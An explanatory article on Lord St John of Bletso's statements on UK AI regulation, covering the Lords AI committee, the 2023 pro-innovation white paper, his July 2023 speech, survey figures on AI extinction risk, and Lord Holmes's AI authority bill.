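# Lord St John of Bletso on AI regulation and the UK's pro-innovation approach

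## Lord St John, the 2017–18 AI committee and the 2023 white paper

Anthony St John, the 22nd Baron St John of Bletso, sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, from 1978 to 2026. He made one substantial speech on regulating artificial intelligence, on 24 July 2023. His other contributions on AI were speeches on a committee's work, a few later remarks and some short questions to ministers. He left no known statement on whether Britain should have a dedicated AI regulator or whether British rules should match those of the European Union or the United States.

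Lord St John inherited his title and his seat in the Lords at the age of 21. He took degrees in Cape Town and at the University of South Africa, added a master's in law at the London School of Economics, and became a solicitor. He worked for years as an oil analyst in the City of London and built up Globix Corporation's British data-centre business, so he already knew something about the hardware AI runs on when he came to AI policy. He sat as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group. AI was never his main subject. His recent written questions listed on TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks Parliament, are about Mozambique, South Sudan, Zimbabwe, carbon credits and the ivory trade.

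Lord St John retired from the House of Lords on 27 March 2026, about a month before a new law ended the seats of the remaining hereditary peers, the members who sat by right of an inherited title. The Lord Speaker notified the House on 13 April, as Westminster Brief's *Retirements of Members* (2026) records, and UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* entry for him gives the same retirement date. An Act of 1999 had removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 stay, and he won election as one of those. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) abolished that exception. It became law on 18 March, and the section that ended the remaining seats took effect on 29 April. The House of Lords Library puts his service at 47 years and 9 months and lists no life peerage for him, though 29 other hereditary members received one. He gave his farewell speech on 17 March in a debate on the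 public finances. Parallel Parliament's *Spring Forecast Statement Debate* (2026) records him telling the House that he would especially miss its select committee work.

### The committee and its report

Lord St John has a record on AI because he sat on one of those committees. In June 2017 the Lords appointed its thirteen members to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Such committees take evidence and make recommendations, which the government is free to decline. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the committee. Its members also included Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who later introduced a bill to create an AI authority.

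Lord Clement-Jones, the committee's chairman, described its work to the House in a debate that Parallel Parliament (2018) reprints from Hansard, the official record. Over nine months, the members received about 225 written submissions, held 22 oral evidence sessions and attended a training session on neural networks. They made 74 recommendations and, by his account, were largely unanimous.

*AI in the UK* (2018), the report of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, said that "AI-specific regulation is not appropriate at this stage" and that existing regulators were best placed to regulate AI in their own sectors, on the condition that they had adequate resources and powers. Lord Clement-Jones later told the House that the committee had in mind bodies including the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office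 (which enforces data protection law) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The committee did not propose a new body alongside them.

The committee proposed a code of five ethical principles. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair, and it should not diminish people's data rights or privacy. Everyone should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI, and no machine should have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The members thought the code could underpin later regulation if it proved necessary.

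The committee left open the possibility of later regulation. It warned that if companies failed to make their systems intelligible, regulators might have to prohibit opaque technology in sensitive areas of life. It also found no consensus on whether existing law was adequate when an AI system's mistake causes harm, and it asked the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to clarify this.

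### What he said about it

Lord St John spoke in both of the Lords debates on the committee's work. The first was on 19 November 2018, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) contains his full speech. Most of it concerns what AI could do for the health service, farming and finance. He complained that the NHS kept its data in unconnected silos, asked what ministers were doing to train more data scientists, and spoke in favour of blockchain. He accepted that "masses" of jobs would be lost and expected others to replace them. Near the end he said that AI needed to be embraced "while respecting privacy, ethics, transparency and good governance", then added, "I wholeheartedly embrace all the recommendations of our report".

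Read literally, that sentence commits him to leaving AI with the existing regulators and giving them the money and powers they would need. The endorsement should count for something, but it is poor evidence of what he would have wanted five years later. Committee members often say such things when their own report is debated, and he did not discuss regulators, new or old, anywhere in the speech. The position he endorsed was also qualified by the words "at this stage".

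He returned to the subject in October 2020, when the Lords Liaison Committee invited some former members of the AI committee to question ministers about progress. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (House of Lords Liaison Committee, 2020), shows that another member, Lord Hollick, asked whether an ethical framework for AI should have a statutory footing. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, replied that existing legal instruments were "sufficient for now" and pointed to data protection and equality law. Lord St John asked how Britain could keep its third place in a world ranking of AI, whether start-ups had enough support, and how to attract foreign talent to the universities. He said only that the country appeared to be doing enough on standards.

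The follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, was published in December 2020 and called for faster action. In a Lords debate on the report on 25 May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones said that in 2018 the committee had thought blanket regulation inappropriate and had preferred to look for gaps in the existing rules. By 2020, he said, it thought it "high time" to decide how to put ethical principles into practice and to set national standards for developing and using AI (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

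By 2022 there was disagreement about how to structure AI regulation, and peers debated it that day. Lord Clement-Jones argued that accountability and transparency needed some "horizontality", meaning common requirements across every sector. Lord Evans of Weardale, a crossbencher who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, preferred what he called a dispersed vertical model. He reasoned that AI would end up embedded in every part of the economy, so each industry's regulator should deal with it as part of that industry's normal business.

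In his speech, which Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate* (2022) also carries, Lord St John named governance as one of the three pillars of the government's AI strategy but said that he would not address it. He wanted to talk about keeping Britain's place as a world leader. He still made two remarks about governance.

Lord St John said twice that it is difficult to apply standards to AI "when it is constantly evolving". That difficulty could be used to argue against detailed legislation, which is slow to amend, or equally for a specialist body dedicated to keeping up with the technology, but he made neither argument.

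He also argued that if Britain wants to export AI products, the countries buying them have to trust them, and that such trust "can be achieved only through collaboration on standards, research and regulation". He wanted engagement with industry, universities and the public sector across the globe, and he asked the minister what the government was doing about international partnerships. His argument for working with other countries on rules was commercial. He named no foreign law as a model, and collaborating on regulation does not require adopting another country's rules.

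### How the white paper was meant to work

Several speakers in that debate, including Lord St John, mentioned a forthcoming white paper, a government document setting out proposed policy. The government published it in March 2023 as *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. A House of Lords Library briefing for peers that summer describes the approach.

The 2023 white paper starts from five principles for anyone developing or using AI. Systems should be safe, secure and robust, as transparent and explainable as the context requires, and fair. Somebody has to be accountable for them and govern their use properly. The fifth principle is contestability and redress when something has gone wrong.

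The white paper's five principles differ from the committee's five. They don't cover education or the common good, and they add that a person should be able to challenge a decision and have it put right.

The government would issue the principles without legal force and leave existing regulators to work out what each one meant in their own field, an approach called sector-led regulation. Fairness in a lending decision differs from fairness in a medical device, and the financial and medical regulators already know their fields. Under the alternative, statutory regulation, Parliament would pass an Act creating legally enforceable duties or a regulator specifically for AI. Ministers decided against that at the outset because "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements on businesses could hold back AI innovation" and make it harder to respond to new technology. They worried in particular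 about small firms and start-ups, which often cannot afford both to build a product and to work through complicated rules.

However, after a first period of voluntary implementation, the government expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. This would require regulators to take the principles into account but leave them free to judge how they apply in a given case. If monitoring showed that the voluntary version worked, the government would not legislate.

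Ministers conceded that some AI risks would fall across regulators' remits or into the gaps between them, which was the scheme's obvious weakness. In 2022 they had proposed only limited coordination, and many of those they consulted argued strongly for more. The white paper therefore gave central government several supporting jobs, without creating a new AI regulator. Central government would monitor how well the framework was working, assess risks across the economy, and scan for new technology and gaps in coverage. It would also educate businesses and the public, support test environments where firms could try out products, and keep the British system compatible with foreign ones.

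The white paper follows the committee's 2018 report on the main point, since both leave AI with existing regulators. It does less to meet the committee's condition about resources and powers, because principles without legal force give regulators a new task but no new powers. In a July 2023 speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *2 Lord St John of Bletso debates involving the Department for Science* (2024), Lord St John welcomed the government's approach as a "light touch".

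The government published its response to the consultation in February 2024 and changed little of the basic design. *All eyes on the regulators as the age of AI dawns* (2024), by the law firm HSF Kramer, says a light-touch, sector-led approach was still favoured, "at least for now". It adds that the risk would fall on existing regulators, some of which had little technical expertise, a worry the committee had already raised. Regulators began to set out their plans. *Charting the course for AI*, a survey by the law firm Linklaters, describes Ofcom drawing parallels between the five principles and its aims for online safety, and pointing to powers it already held under the Online Safety Act. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England also explained their approaches. Oversight is still spread across several regulators, with no single AI authority, according to *AI regulation in the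 UK*, a more recent guide by the law firm Bird & Bird.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to sift job applications, and the tool rejects a woman who suspects it marks down people with career breaks.

Under the sector-led approach, the applicant has no AI-specific law to invoke, but she can use existing law. If the tool's results are discriminatory, they may breach the Equality Act 2010, and she can bring a claim. Data protection law requires AI systems to process personal data fairly, so she can also complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. The white paper's principles would affect her only indirectly. They might lead the Commissioner to issue guidance telling employers to explain how such tools work and to offer a way of challenging the result, but she could not sue anyone for ignoring a principle. In practice, she would have difficulty getting evidence,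 since she may not know that software rejected her, let alone how it scored her.

A statute on AI could impose duties on employers before anyone complains. Parliament might require all employers that screen applicants with AI to tell them so, test the software for bias and have a person review contested rejections, and it might let a regulator fine those that don't. A rejected applicant would then need to show only that the employer had skipped a required step, without having to prove discrimination. But every employer using such software would have to do the testing and the paperwork, including a ten-person firm whose software had never treated anyone unfairly.

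The "due regard" duty that the government held in reserve would have required the Information Commissioner to consider fairness and redress when deciding how to act on complaints like hers. It would have helped her less than it might seem to, because it would have given the employer no new duties towards her.

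## The speech of 24 July 2023

Nearly four months after the white paper came out, the House of Lords spent an afternoon debating advanced AI. Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher and an engineer at the consultancy Atkins, proposed the debate. His motion asked the House only to take note of the technology, its risks and the ways of regulating it, so members could discuss government policy freely without having to vote on it. Hansard (2023) gives the debate in full. Lord St John began speaking at 17:23 and spoke for about seven minutes. The speech is his longest statement of his views on regulating AI.

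He opened by recalling that one of the 2017–18 committee's conclusions was "the necessity for joined-up thinking when it comes to regulation", and he returned to joined-up thinking in his last lines. In between he briefly covered healthcare, education, climate, productivity, jobs, extinction, public trust and the benefits system. His remarks on regulation come to about a dozen sentences, some of which do little more than name a topic.

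### What he asked for

Lord St John addressed government policy in one sentence, saying that "DCMS appears to be taking a light touch" and welcoming it. He named the wrong department, which was an easy mistake. DCMS, the culture department, had lost its digital work in February 2023 to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had published the white paper. He also didn't name the white paper or mention its five principles or the "due regard" duty. He plainly approved of the general direction, but it is impossible to tell whether he had a view on the details.

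He then turned to what he thought was missing, telling the House, "Regulators need cross-collaboration and cross-regulation to solve the biggest problems", without saying which regulators or which problems. He wanted more evidence gathering and more case studies, and he wanted regulators to train their own staff in the new technology because they could hardly deal with its safety risks otherwise. He welcomed the new task force on AI and public funding for research on responsible AI. He also called for "building ecosystems for different regulators" to help rejuvenate AI's supply chain, but it is unclear what he meant.

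He observed that financial services had much tighter regulation of AI than any other sector. The remark could support either side. Finance might show that an existing regulator can cope with AI, which was the government's case for leaving the job to such regulators. Or it might show how far the other sectors have to catch up, which would presumably take more than light-touch regulation. Lord St John moved straight on to training without saying which he meant.

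Near the end of the speech he called for "a co-ordinated approach across all government departments" to agree an AI strategy. He had just described the public sector as slow to use AI, so he was mostly asking departments to adopt it together rather than proposing regulation. His example was the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought could do much more with its data to run efficiently and support people. A national AI strategy already existed, and he had discussed it in the Lords the year before, so he may have meant one that departments would actually follow.

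### Extinction, general AI and a pause

Lord St John rejected what he called the "alarmist approach" to AI risk. He did not believe "there is an existential threat while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning systems built for particular kinds of task. He described general AI, which could match people at any intellectual task, as "a theoretical concept" that nobody had yet achieved.

He was saying that the AI of 2023 wouldn't wipe anyone out, but he left open what would happen if developers succeeded in building general AI, as several companies were already trying to do. Even ChatGPT, whose growth he had described a few minutes earlier, didn't fit neatly into the narrow category, since the same program could write an essay, a song or software.

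AI has advanced a great deal since the speech. By October 2026, when *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) was published, OpenAI's models were proving long-open conjectures in mathematics, and general-purpose models could finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Other peers gave reasons to doubt that narrow AI was safe even in 2023. Lord Anderson of Ipswich, a crossbench lawyer who had just reviewed the surveillance powers of the intelligence agencies, described how chemists use data on toxic molecules to screen out dangerous drugs. He said someone could use a generative model to search for new nerve agents with the same data. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, worried less about a takeover by superintelligence than about society coming to depend on linked networks whose failure could take down the electricity grid or the internet.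 Neither man was describing human extinction, but neither danger requires general AI, so drawing the line where Lord St John did leaves out much that a government would want to prevent.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, and thousands of people in the industry signed it. Lord St John acknowledged the growing calls for a moratorium but said, "I do not believe that that is possible". He didn't explain why, or say whether he would want one if it were possible.

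Lord Skidelsky, the economic historian, spoke next. He argued that no state has an incentive to stop funding AI that promises it a military advantage, so nobody will pause in the middle of the race, and the race itself has to end. He concluded that only international cooperation could prevent uncontrollable consequences, and that there was very little of it. Lord Watson of Wyre Forest, a former deputy leader of the Labour Party, had similarly called the situation an international prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by pressing on even though all would be better off stopping together. He was more hopeful, because statecraft had averted nuclear war for sixty years. Lord St John may have had similar reasoning in mind, but he did not make this argument himself.

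### Where the extinction figure came from

The day before the debate, Lord St John had listened to a podcast called "The AI Dilemma". He told the House he had been alarmed to hear that half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI.

The podcast was a recording of a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. The episode's page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the extinction figure first among its takeaways. In *The AI Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin also gave the growth figures that Lord St John used in his speech: Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Lord St John named Google instead of Instagram.

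In their talk, Harris and Raskin mainly objected that a handful of companies were racing to release AI to the public before anyone knew it was safe, and they wanted releases to go much more slowly. They thought the concern about extinction was real, but told their audience that they hadn't come to discuss an "AGI apocalypse". Lord St John repeated their figures but went on to welcome a light-touch approach to regulation.

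The 10% figure goes back to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) responded. In one question, it asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.

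AI Impacts put that question to only a random subset of the respondents, and 162 people answered it. The margin of error on "half" is therefore about eight percentage points either way, before allowing for who chose to take part. The 10% also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future to machines, though both the podcast and Lord St John mentioned only extinction.

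The answer is also strange. AI Impacts asked another subset for the chance that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment by any route, and their median was lower, at 5%. Losing control is only one of those routes, so it can't be likelier than all of them together. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be noise, since different people answered each question, or that a specific story feels more probable than a vague one.

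AI Impacts got a similar result when it repeated the survey in October 2023, three months after the debate, with 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 51% of the 661 people who answered the question about control gave a chance of 10% or more. Other wordings produced lower numbers. On a broader question about the long-run effects of AI, the share who put at least 10% on an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Lord St John had therefore quoted a real finding, though it came from the question that produced the most worrying answers.

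It is debatable how much weight the survey's results deserve. Some researchers suspect that its funding has influenced how it frames these questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has supported campaigns about existential risk. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that the invitations did not mention risk, that very few people dropped out at the extinction questions, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The last point is a good answer to the suspicion that worried people had flooded the survey, but it gives less support to the forecasts, because people who have barely thought about a question aren't likely to answer it well. Grace and colleagues also warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting.

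By contrast, when a University College London survey asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the survey was done in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived. Grace puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for the AI Impacts survey of 2023. The two findings can both be true, since a researcher may give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Inside an AI lab, a figure like 10% can also be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

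Lord St John would have found some support among the researchers he was quoting. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about AI risk came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Only 5% said much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. His reassurance about narrow AI doesn't really answer their forecast, because AI Impacts had asked about "future advanced AI systems" and he replied about present ones.

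### How far others wanted to go

Lord Ravensdale called the white paper "a pretty sensible approach" that events had partly overtaken, and he worried about speed. He suggested that, as a minimum, the government could soon put its five principles "on a statutory footing" to give regulators stronger powers. He argued that governments can't regulate what they don't understand, so he also wanted a new public research body for AI, modelled on the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science. He said these measures, together with proper funding, were the basis of an AI bill.

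Lord Ravensdale and Lord St John both thought the state knew too little about AI. Lord Ravensdale wanted Parliament to act on this, while Lord St John asked for training, evidence and collaboration and did not mention legislation.

Lord Clement-Jones was much harsher. He accepted most of what the white paper said about risks, but thought its remedy would amount to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles", and would fail completely wherever there was no regulator. He said existing law put no general obligation on developers to make their systems transparent and explainable, and left liability for a system's failures very unclear. He still wanted cross-sector rules proportionate to risk, with additional rules for fields such as finance, all underpinned by common standards for testing and audit. He said business itself needed "clear central co-ordination and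 oversight, not a patchwork".

Lord Clement-Jones and Lord St John had endorsed the same recommendations in 2018. Five years later both were still asking for coordination, but Lord Clement-Jones attacked the government's policy while Lord St John welcomed it.

### The minister's reply

Viscount Camrose, a junior minister at DSIT, answered for the government. He said the principles would go together with work "to strengthen the evidence base on trustworthy AI", a point he credited to Lord Ravensdale and Lord St John. This was the only time he mentioned Lord St John by name. He also cited a £31 million research grant that year for responsible and trustworthy AI, and the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding and would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

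He was vaguer about training. He recognised "the importance of regulator upskilling and co-ordination", which several members had raised, and said that the white paper's central functions would help existing regulators apply the principles. He added that the planned test environment for firms would help to build best practice. He announced no budget or timetable for training regulators.

Lord Camrose told the House that the government was speeding up its work on the central functions, and that these would cover existential risks. He called the white paper a first step and said that ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed". He did not take up Lord Ravensdale's suggestion of putting the principles into law.

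### Light touch and coordination

In the speech, Lord St John asked for light-touch regulation and more coordination, and it isn't obvious that a government can deliver both.

Regulation can stay light while regulators share what they know and train their staff, if "light" describes the burden on companies. These steps give no firm a new duty, and some firms may have less to do. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treats customers and to the Information Commissioner for how it uses their data. The bank has to satisfy both regulators even if they differ on what counts as a proper explanation for refusing a loan. Agreeing on one standard would save the bank work and give the customer a clearer answer.

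Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former Bishop of Oxford, proposed a version of this in the debate. He accepted the government's reason for not creating a new AI regulator, which was that AI works very differently in different fields, but he found its plans far too vague. He wanted a central body with a clear remit to watch developments across every field and raise ethical concerns, leaving the details to the sector regulators. He thought this body would not need regulatory powers for now, but that a regulator might be needed later.

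Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, argued for light regulation. He said Britain already had a competitive edge in AI, which lay legislators could easily damage with rules that suppressed what experts and markets were producing. He thought the government had found the right balance and should never copy the EU's more prescriptive approach. His argument is compatible with better coordination among regulators, provided it doesn't add requirements for firms.

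But coordination without legal force tends to be weak, and a coordinating body that ministers can neglect is little help to regulators who disagree with one another. The then Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on the 2017–18 committee with Lord St John, gave the House the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The government had set it up five years earlier, and people had hoped it would oversee and coordinate work across the sectors. He said it began well but never got an independent legal footing, and had become less and less central to the government's thinking.

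Better coordination between regulators also won't help where there is no sector regulator. The bank in the example has two regulators that can meet, but no sector regulator oversees how ordinary employers use software to hire people. Lord Clement-Jones was right to press this point.

Lord St John himself asked for evidence and case studies. The companies that build and use AI systems hold much of the best evidence about how those systems fail, and they have little reason to publish it. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who spent most of his speech on extinction, said that the public interest far outweighed commercial secrecy, and that good practice should include outside audits and incident reporting. If firms won't do those things voluntarily, a government has to require them, which makes regulation heavier.

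Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, said it might be right in the short term to make sure that existing regulators took AI into account, but that in the longer term there had to be "specific overarching regulation". Lord Browne of Ladyton, also Labour, doubted that waiting helped businesses, because firms that know regulation is coming can plan better if the government tells them early what it will be.

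On balance, Lord St John's welcome for the government's policy is consistent with most of what he requested. Regulators can collaborate, train and gather at least some evidence without a new law, if the collaboration and training are funded. His request for "cross-regulation", a term he used only once, is harder to interpret. A light-touch approach can accommodate it if he meant regulators working together across their boundaries. But if he meant common rules for every sector, his position was much closer to Lord Clement-Jones's than his welcome for the policy suggests.

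## Lord Holmes's bill for an AI authority and the 2024 second reading

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a former committee colleague of Lord St John, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, four months after Lord St John's speech. The bill proposed the kind of coordinating body that the white paper had left out. It was a Private Member's Bill, which an individual member introduces without the government's backing, and few such bills become law. Lord St John did not speak in either of the Lords debates on it.

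### The nine clauses

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* is only five pages long. Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State to create an AI authority with eleven functions. About half repeat jobs that the white paper had given to central government, such as assessing risks across the economy and scanning for new technology. The others go further, requiring the authority to look for gaps between regulators' responsibilities, coordinate a review of existing law, accredit independent AI auditors, and make sure that regulators take account of AI and treat it consistently.

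Clause 1 gives the authority no power to issue instructions, so it is unclear how it would get a reluctant regulator to cooperate. A minister could also change the authority's functions or dissolve it, after a consultation and with the approval of both Houses.

Clause 2 would put the white paper's five principles into law, along with several more. Under the additional principles, businesses should be open about using AI and test it thoroughly. AI should be inclusive by design and meet the needs of older, disabled and poorer people, and any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits. But only the authority would have to "have regard to" these principles. The duty ministers were holding in reserve would have applied to the regulators, who have the enforcement powers, so on this point the government's fallback was arguably stronger than the bill.

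Clause 3 would require the authority to build regulatory sandboxes with the regulators. These are supervised trials of new products with real customers. Each test would be small and have a clear objective, and firms would get help working out how to protect the consumers taking part.

Clauses 4 and 5 place the heaviest duties on firms. Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to designate an AI officer, responsible for keeping that use safe, ethical and unbiased. Anyone training an AI system would have to give the authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and assure it that they had informed consent to use them. Suppliers would have to give customers clear labels and "health warnings", and a chance to refuse consent in advance. Businesses would also have to let accredited auditors inspect their systems.

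Clause 6 requires a long-term programme of public engagement, which Lord Holmes thought was probably the most important part of the bill. Clause 7 defines AI broadly enough to include chatbots and most software that makes predictions or recommendations. A plumber who works alone and drafts quotes with a chatbot would therefore need an AI officer, and would presumably have to take on the role personally.

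The bill creates no offences itself, but clause 8 would let ministers create them and set fees and fines through regulations that both Houses would have to approve. The bill only outlines the authority, the AI officers and the labels, and ministers would also settle the details by regulation. Clause 9 applies the bill to the whole of the UK.

Lord Holmes asked where people could go if an AI tool wrongly rejected their job application. His bill would have helped them somewhat by requiring the employer to have an officer responsible for keeping the tool unbiased and to let auditors examine it. However, the bill's labelling duty protected customers, not job applicants, so applicants might never have learned that software had rejected them. The bill also did not include handling complaints among the authority's functions.

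### The debate of 22 March 2024

The House debated the bill's general principles at second reading, on a Friday morning. Hansard's *Second Reading* shows Lord Holmes keen to present the authority as small. He denied that he wanted a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and said its scope would not be much bigger than that of the unit the government was setting up inside DSIT. It would look across the existing regulators, judge whether they were competent to deal with AI and point out the gaps. He also argued that if the five principles were good enough for the white paper, the government should be willing to put them into law.

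His description fits clause 1 well but the rest of the bill less well. A small body that checks on other regulators and a legal duty on every business that uses AI are separate proposals, and a peer could easily have supported the first and opposed the second.

Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative and former cabinet minister, called the bill a "heroic first shot" at legislation. He saw a choice between the bill's top-down regulation and the government's bottom-up approach of delegating to individual regulators, and he expected the two to converge eventually. He had searched the government's papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, but found none. In education alone, he named a department and three other bodies and asked which of them was looking at the use of AI to mark homework. He wanted the bill's search for regulatory gaps to survive even if the rest of the bill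 failed.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, wanted more radical change. He said that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for individual markets, and that AI needed consistent standards. He thought regulation had become too complex to work, so the rules should be few and simple. Oversight had to be open and independent, so he did not want it left to a small unit within a ministry. He was happy for much of the work to be self-regulation, backed by the courts and Parliament.

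Lord Thomas thought the government's fundamental flaw was "leaving the current regulatory system in place", but the bill would also have kept that system and added an authority on top. He and Lord Holmes agreed on the need for common principles but seem to have had rather different systems in mind.

Viscount Camrose, still the minister responsible, opposed the bill for the government. He said existing regulators could act on AI straight away within their own remits, while legislating too soon could produce rules that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He thought a central function inside DSIT was enough for now, though the government might later review whether it belonged there. He also argued that compulsory AI officers could quickly become a burden out of proportion to the risk of most AI uses, and that nobody had yet shown that labelling technology worked at scale.

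He also announced that the government was providing £10 million to build up regulators' AI skills. The previous July, he had had no money to announce for training regulators. The government had asked key regulators to publish their plans by 30 April and still expected to introduce the "due regard" duty later.

His argument about timing was reasonable for labels and AI officers, because a bad rule could cost thousands of firms money. It was weaker against a body whose main job would be to find the gaps, since the government said it needed to know where they were before it could legislate.

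### Lord St John's requests and the bill

Lord St John is not among the 21 peers on UK Parliament's list of speakers for the second reading, and Hansard has no speech or intervention by him in that debate or at third reading in May. Little can be concluded from this, because most members of the House did not speak either. The bill passed both stages without a vote, so no peer has a voting record on it.

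Lord St John's requests in July 2023 overlap with the bill to varying degrees, though this is not evidence of how he would have voted. His call for regulators to collaborate is close to the authority's job of aligning their approach, and his request for more evidence overlaps with its work on monitoring risks. The overlap on training is weaker. The bill provides for educating businesses and the public but does not mention regulators' own staff, although the authority would probably have needed to teach some of them about AI to make sure regulators took account of it.

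The bill contains or allows for a new public body, duties on firms and penalties, none of which Lord St John had asked for. The government's alternative matched his requests at least as well as the bill did, since it offered coordination, risk monitoring and a training budget without a statute.

Lord St John's welcome for a light touch doesn't settle whether he supported the bill, because peers who wanted light regulation disagreed about it. Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a crossbencher and doctor, spoke in favour of the bill and called for "a light-touch regulator that goes across many domains". Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, also wanted proportionate regulation, but said she could not support the bill because she disagreed with having an AI authority at all.

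### From third reading to a second attempt

Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024) records that nobody tabled an amendment, so Lord Holmes moved on 24 April 2024 to skip the line-by-line committee stage. The bill therefore missed the scrutiny it needed. In clause 5, for example, the duties on suppliers are ungrammatical because they come under the words "any person involved in training AI must".

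Only four peers spoke at third reading on 10 May, according to Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024). Lord Holmes warned that without a British law, businesses looking for certainty would follow the EU's. Lord Camrose repeated that the government did not support the bill, though he did not rule out later legislation. He said a new advisory service, with up to £2 million of funding, would help firms whose questions fell under several regulators. Lord Leong, for Labour, said that a Labour government "would urgently introduce binding regulation".

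The House passed the bill and sent it to the Commons, which never debated it. Later that month the prime minister called a general election, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Labour won the election in July.

Lord Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) shows. This first reading was a formality without debate. The bill had not become law when the session ended in spring 2026, so it also lapsed.

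On 4 June 2026 Lord Holmes tried a different approach, using an hour's debate to ask ministers about the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard, 2026). By then Lord St John had been retired from the House for ten weeks, and the government had changed its plans. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, reminded his own side that the King's Speech of 2024 had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and asked why ministers had dropped the promise. Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed the minister on the same point before she finished.

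Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand the risks and competition in their own sectors. The government therefore believed that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". It had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI, and it planned a bill to let businesses test new products in sandboxes across the economy. Sandboxes were also the least controversial part of Lord Holmes's bill, and the government had always supported them.

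### One regulator or many

The best argument for a dedicated body is that some uses of AI have no regulator, a gap Lord Clement-Jones had pointed out in 2023. Lord Holmes asked Baroness Lloyd what happens in a field with "no competent regulator". She replied that all regulation has to balance consistency against context, and that the regulator for each market is well placed to apply its own objectives to the new technology. This is a fair answer to the complaint that rules differ between sectors, but it doesn't answer Lord Holmes's question about fields without a regulator.

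Lord Thomas again argued for consistency that day. He listed the problems that AI raises for lawyers, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and automated decisions, and said they were exactly the same as in other sectors. He wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary, and preferably a single regulator. Baroness Lloyd thought that a single AI regulator in legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing ones. She may be right, but common principles don't require a single regulator. Lord Harper, who opposed a single regulator, suggested a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. This closely resembles the "due regard" duty that his own party's government had planned but never introduced.

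Peers on both sides cited the shortage of experts. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, said in 2024 that people with the necessary skills would not be widely available, and that a regulator with too much else on its agenda would produce something "dilute and feeble". Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, drew the opposite conclusion because he thought the authority would need vast resources to oversee other regulators, monitor risks across the economy and support innovation all at once. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in 2026, thought it impossible for one regulator to cover business, health, education, defence and the media.

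If experts are scarce, it makes sense to put some of them in a small central team that advises everyone else. But that doesn't show that the team needs its own Act of Parliament, since DSIT could employ the same people.

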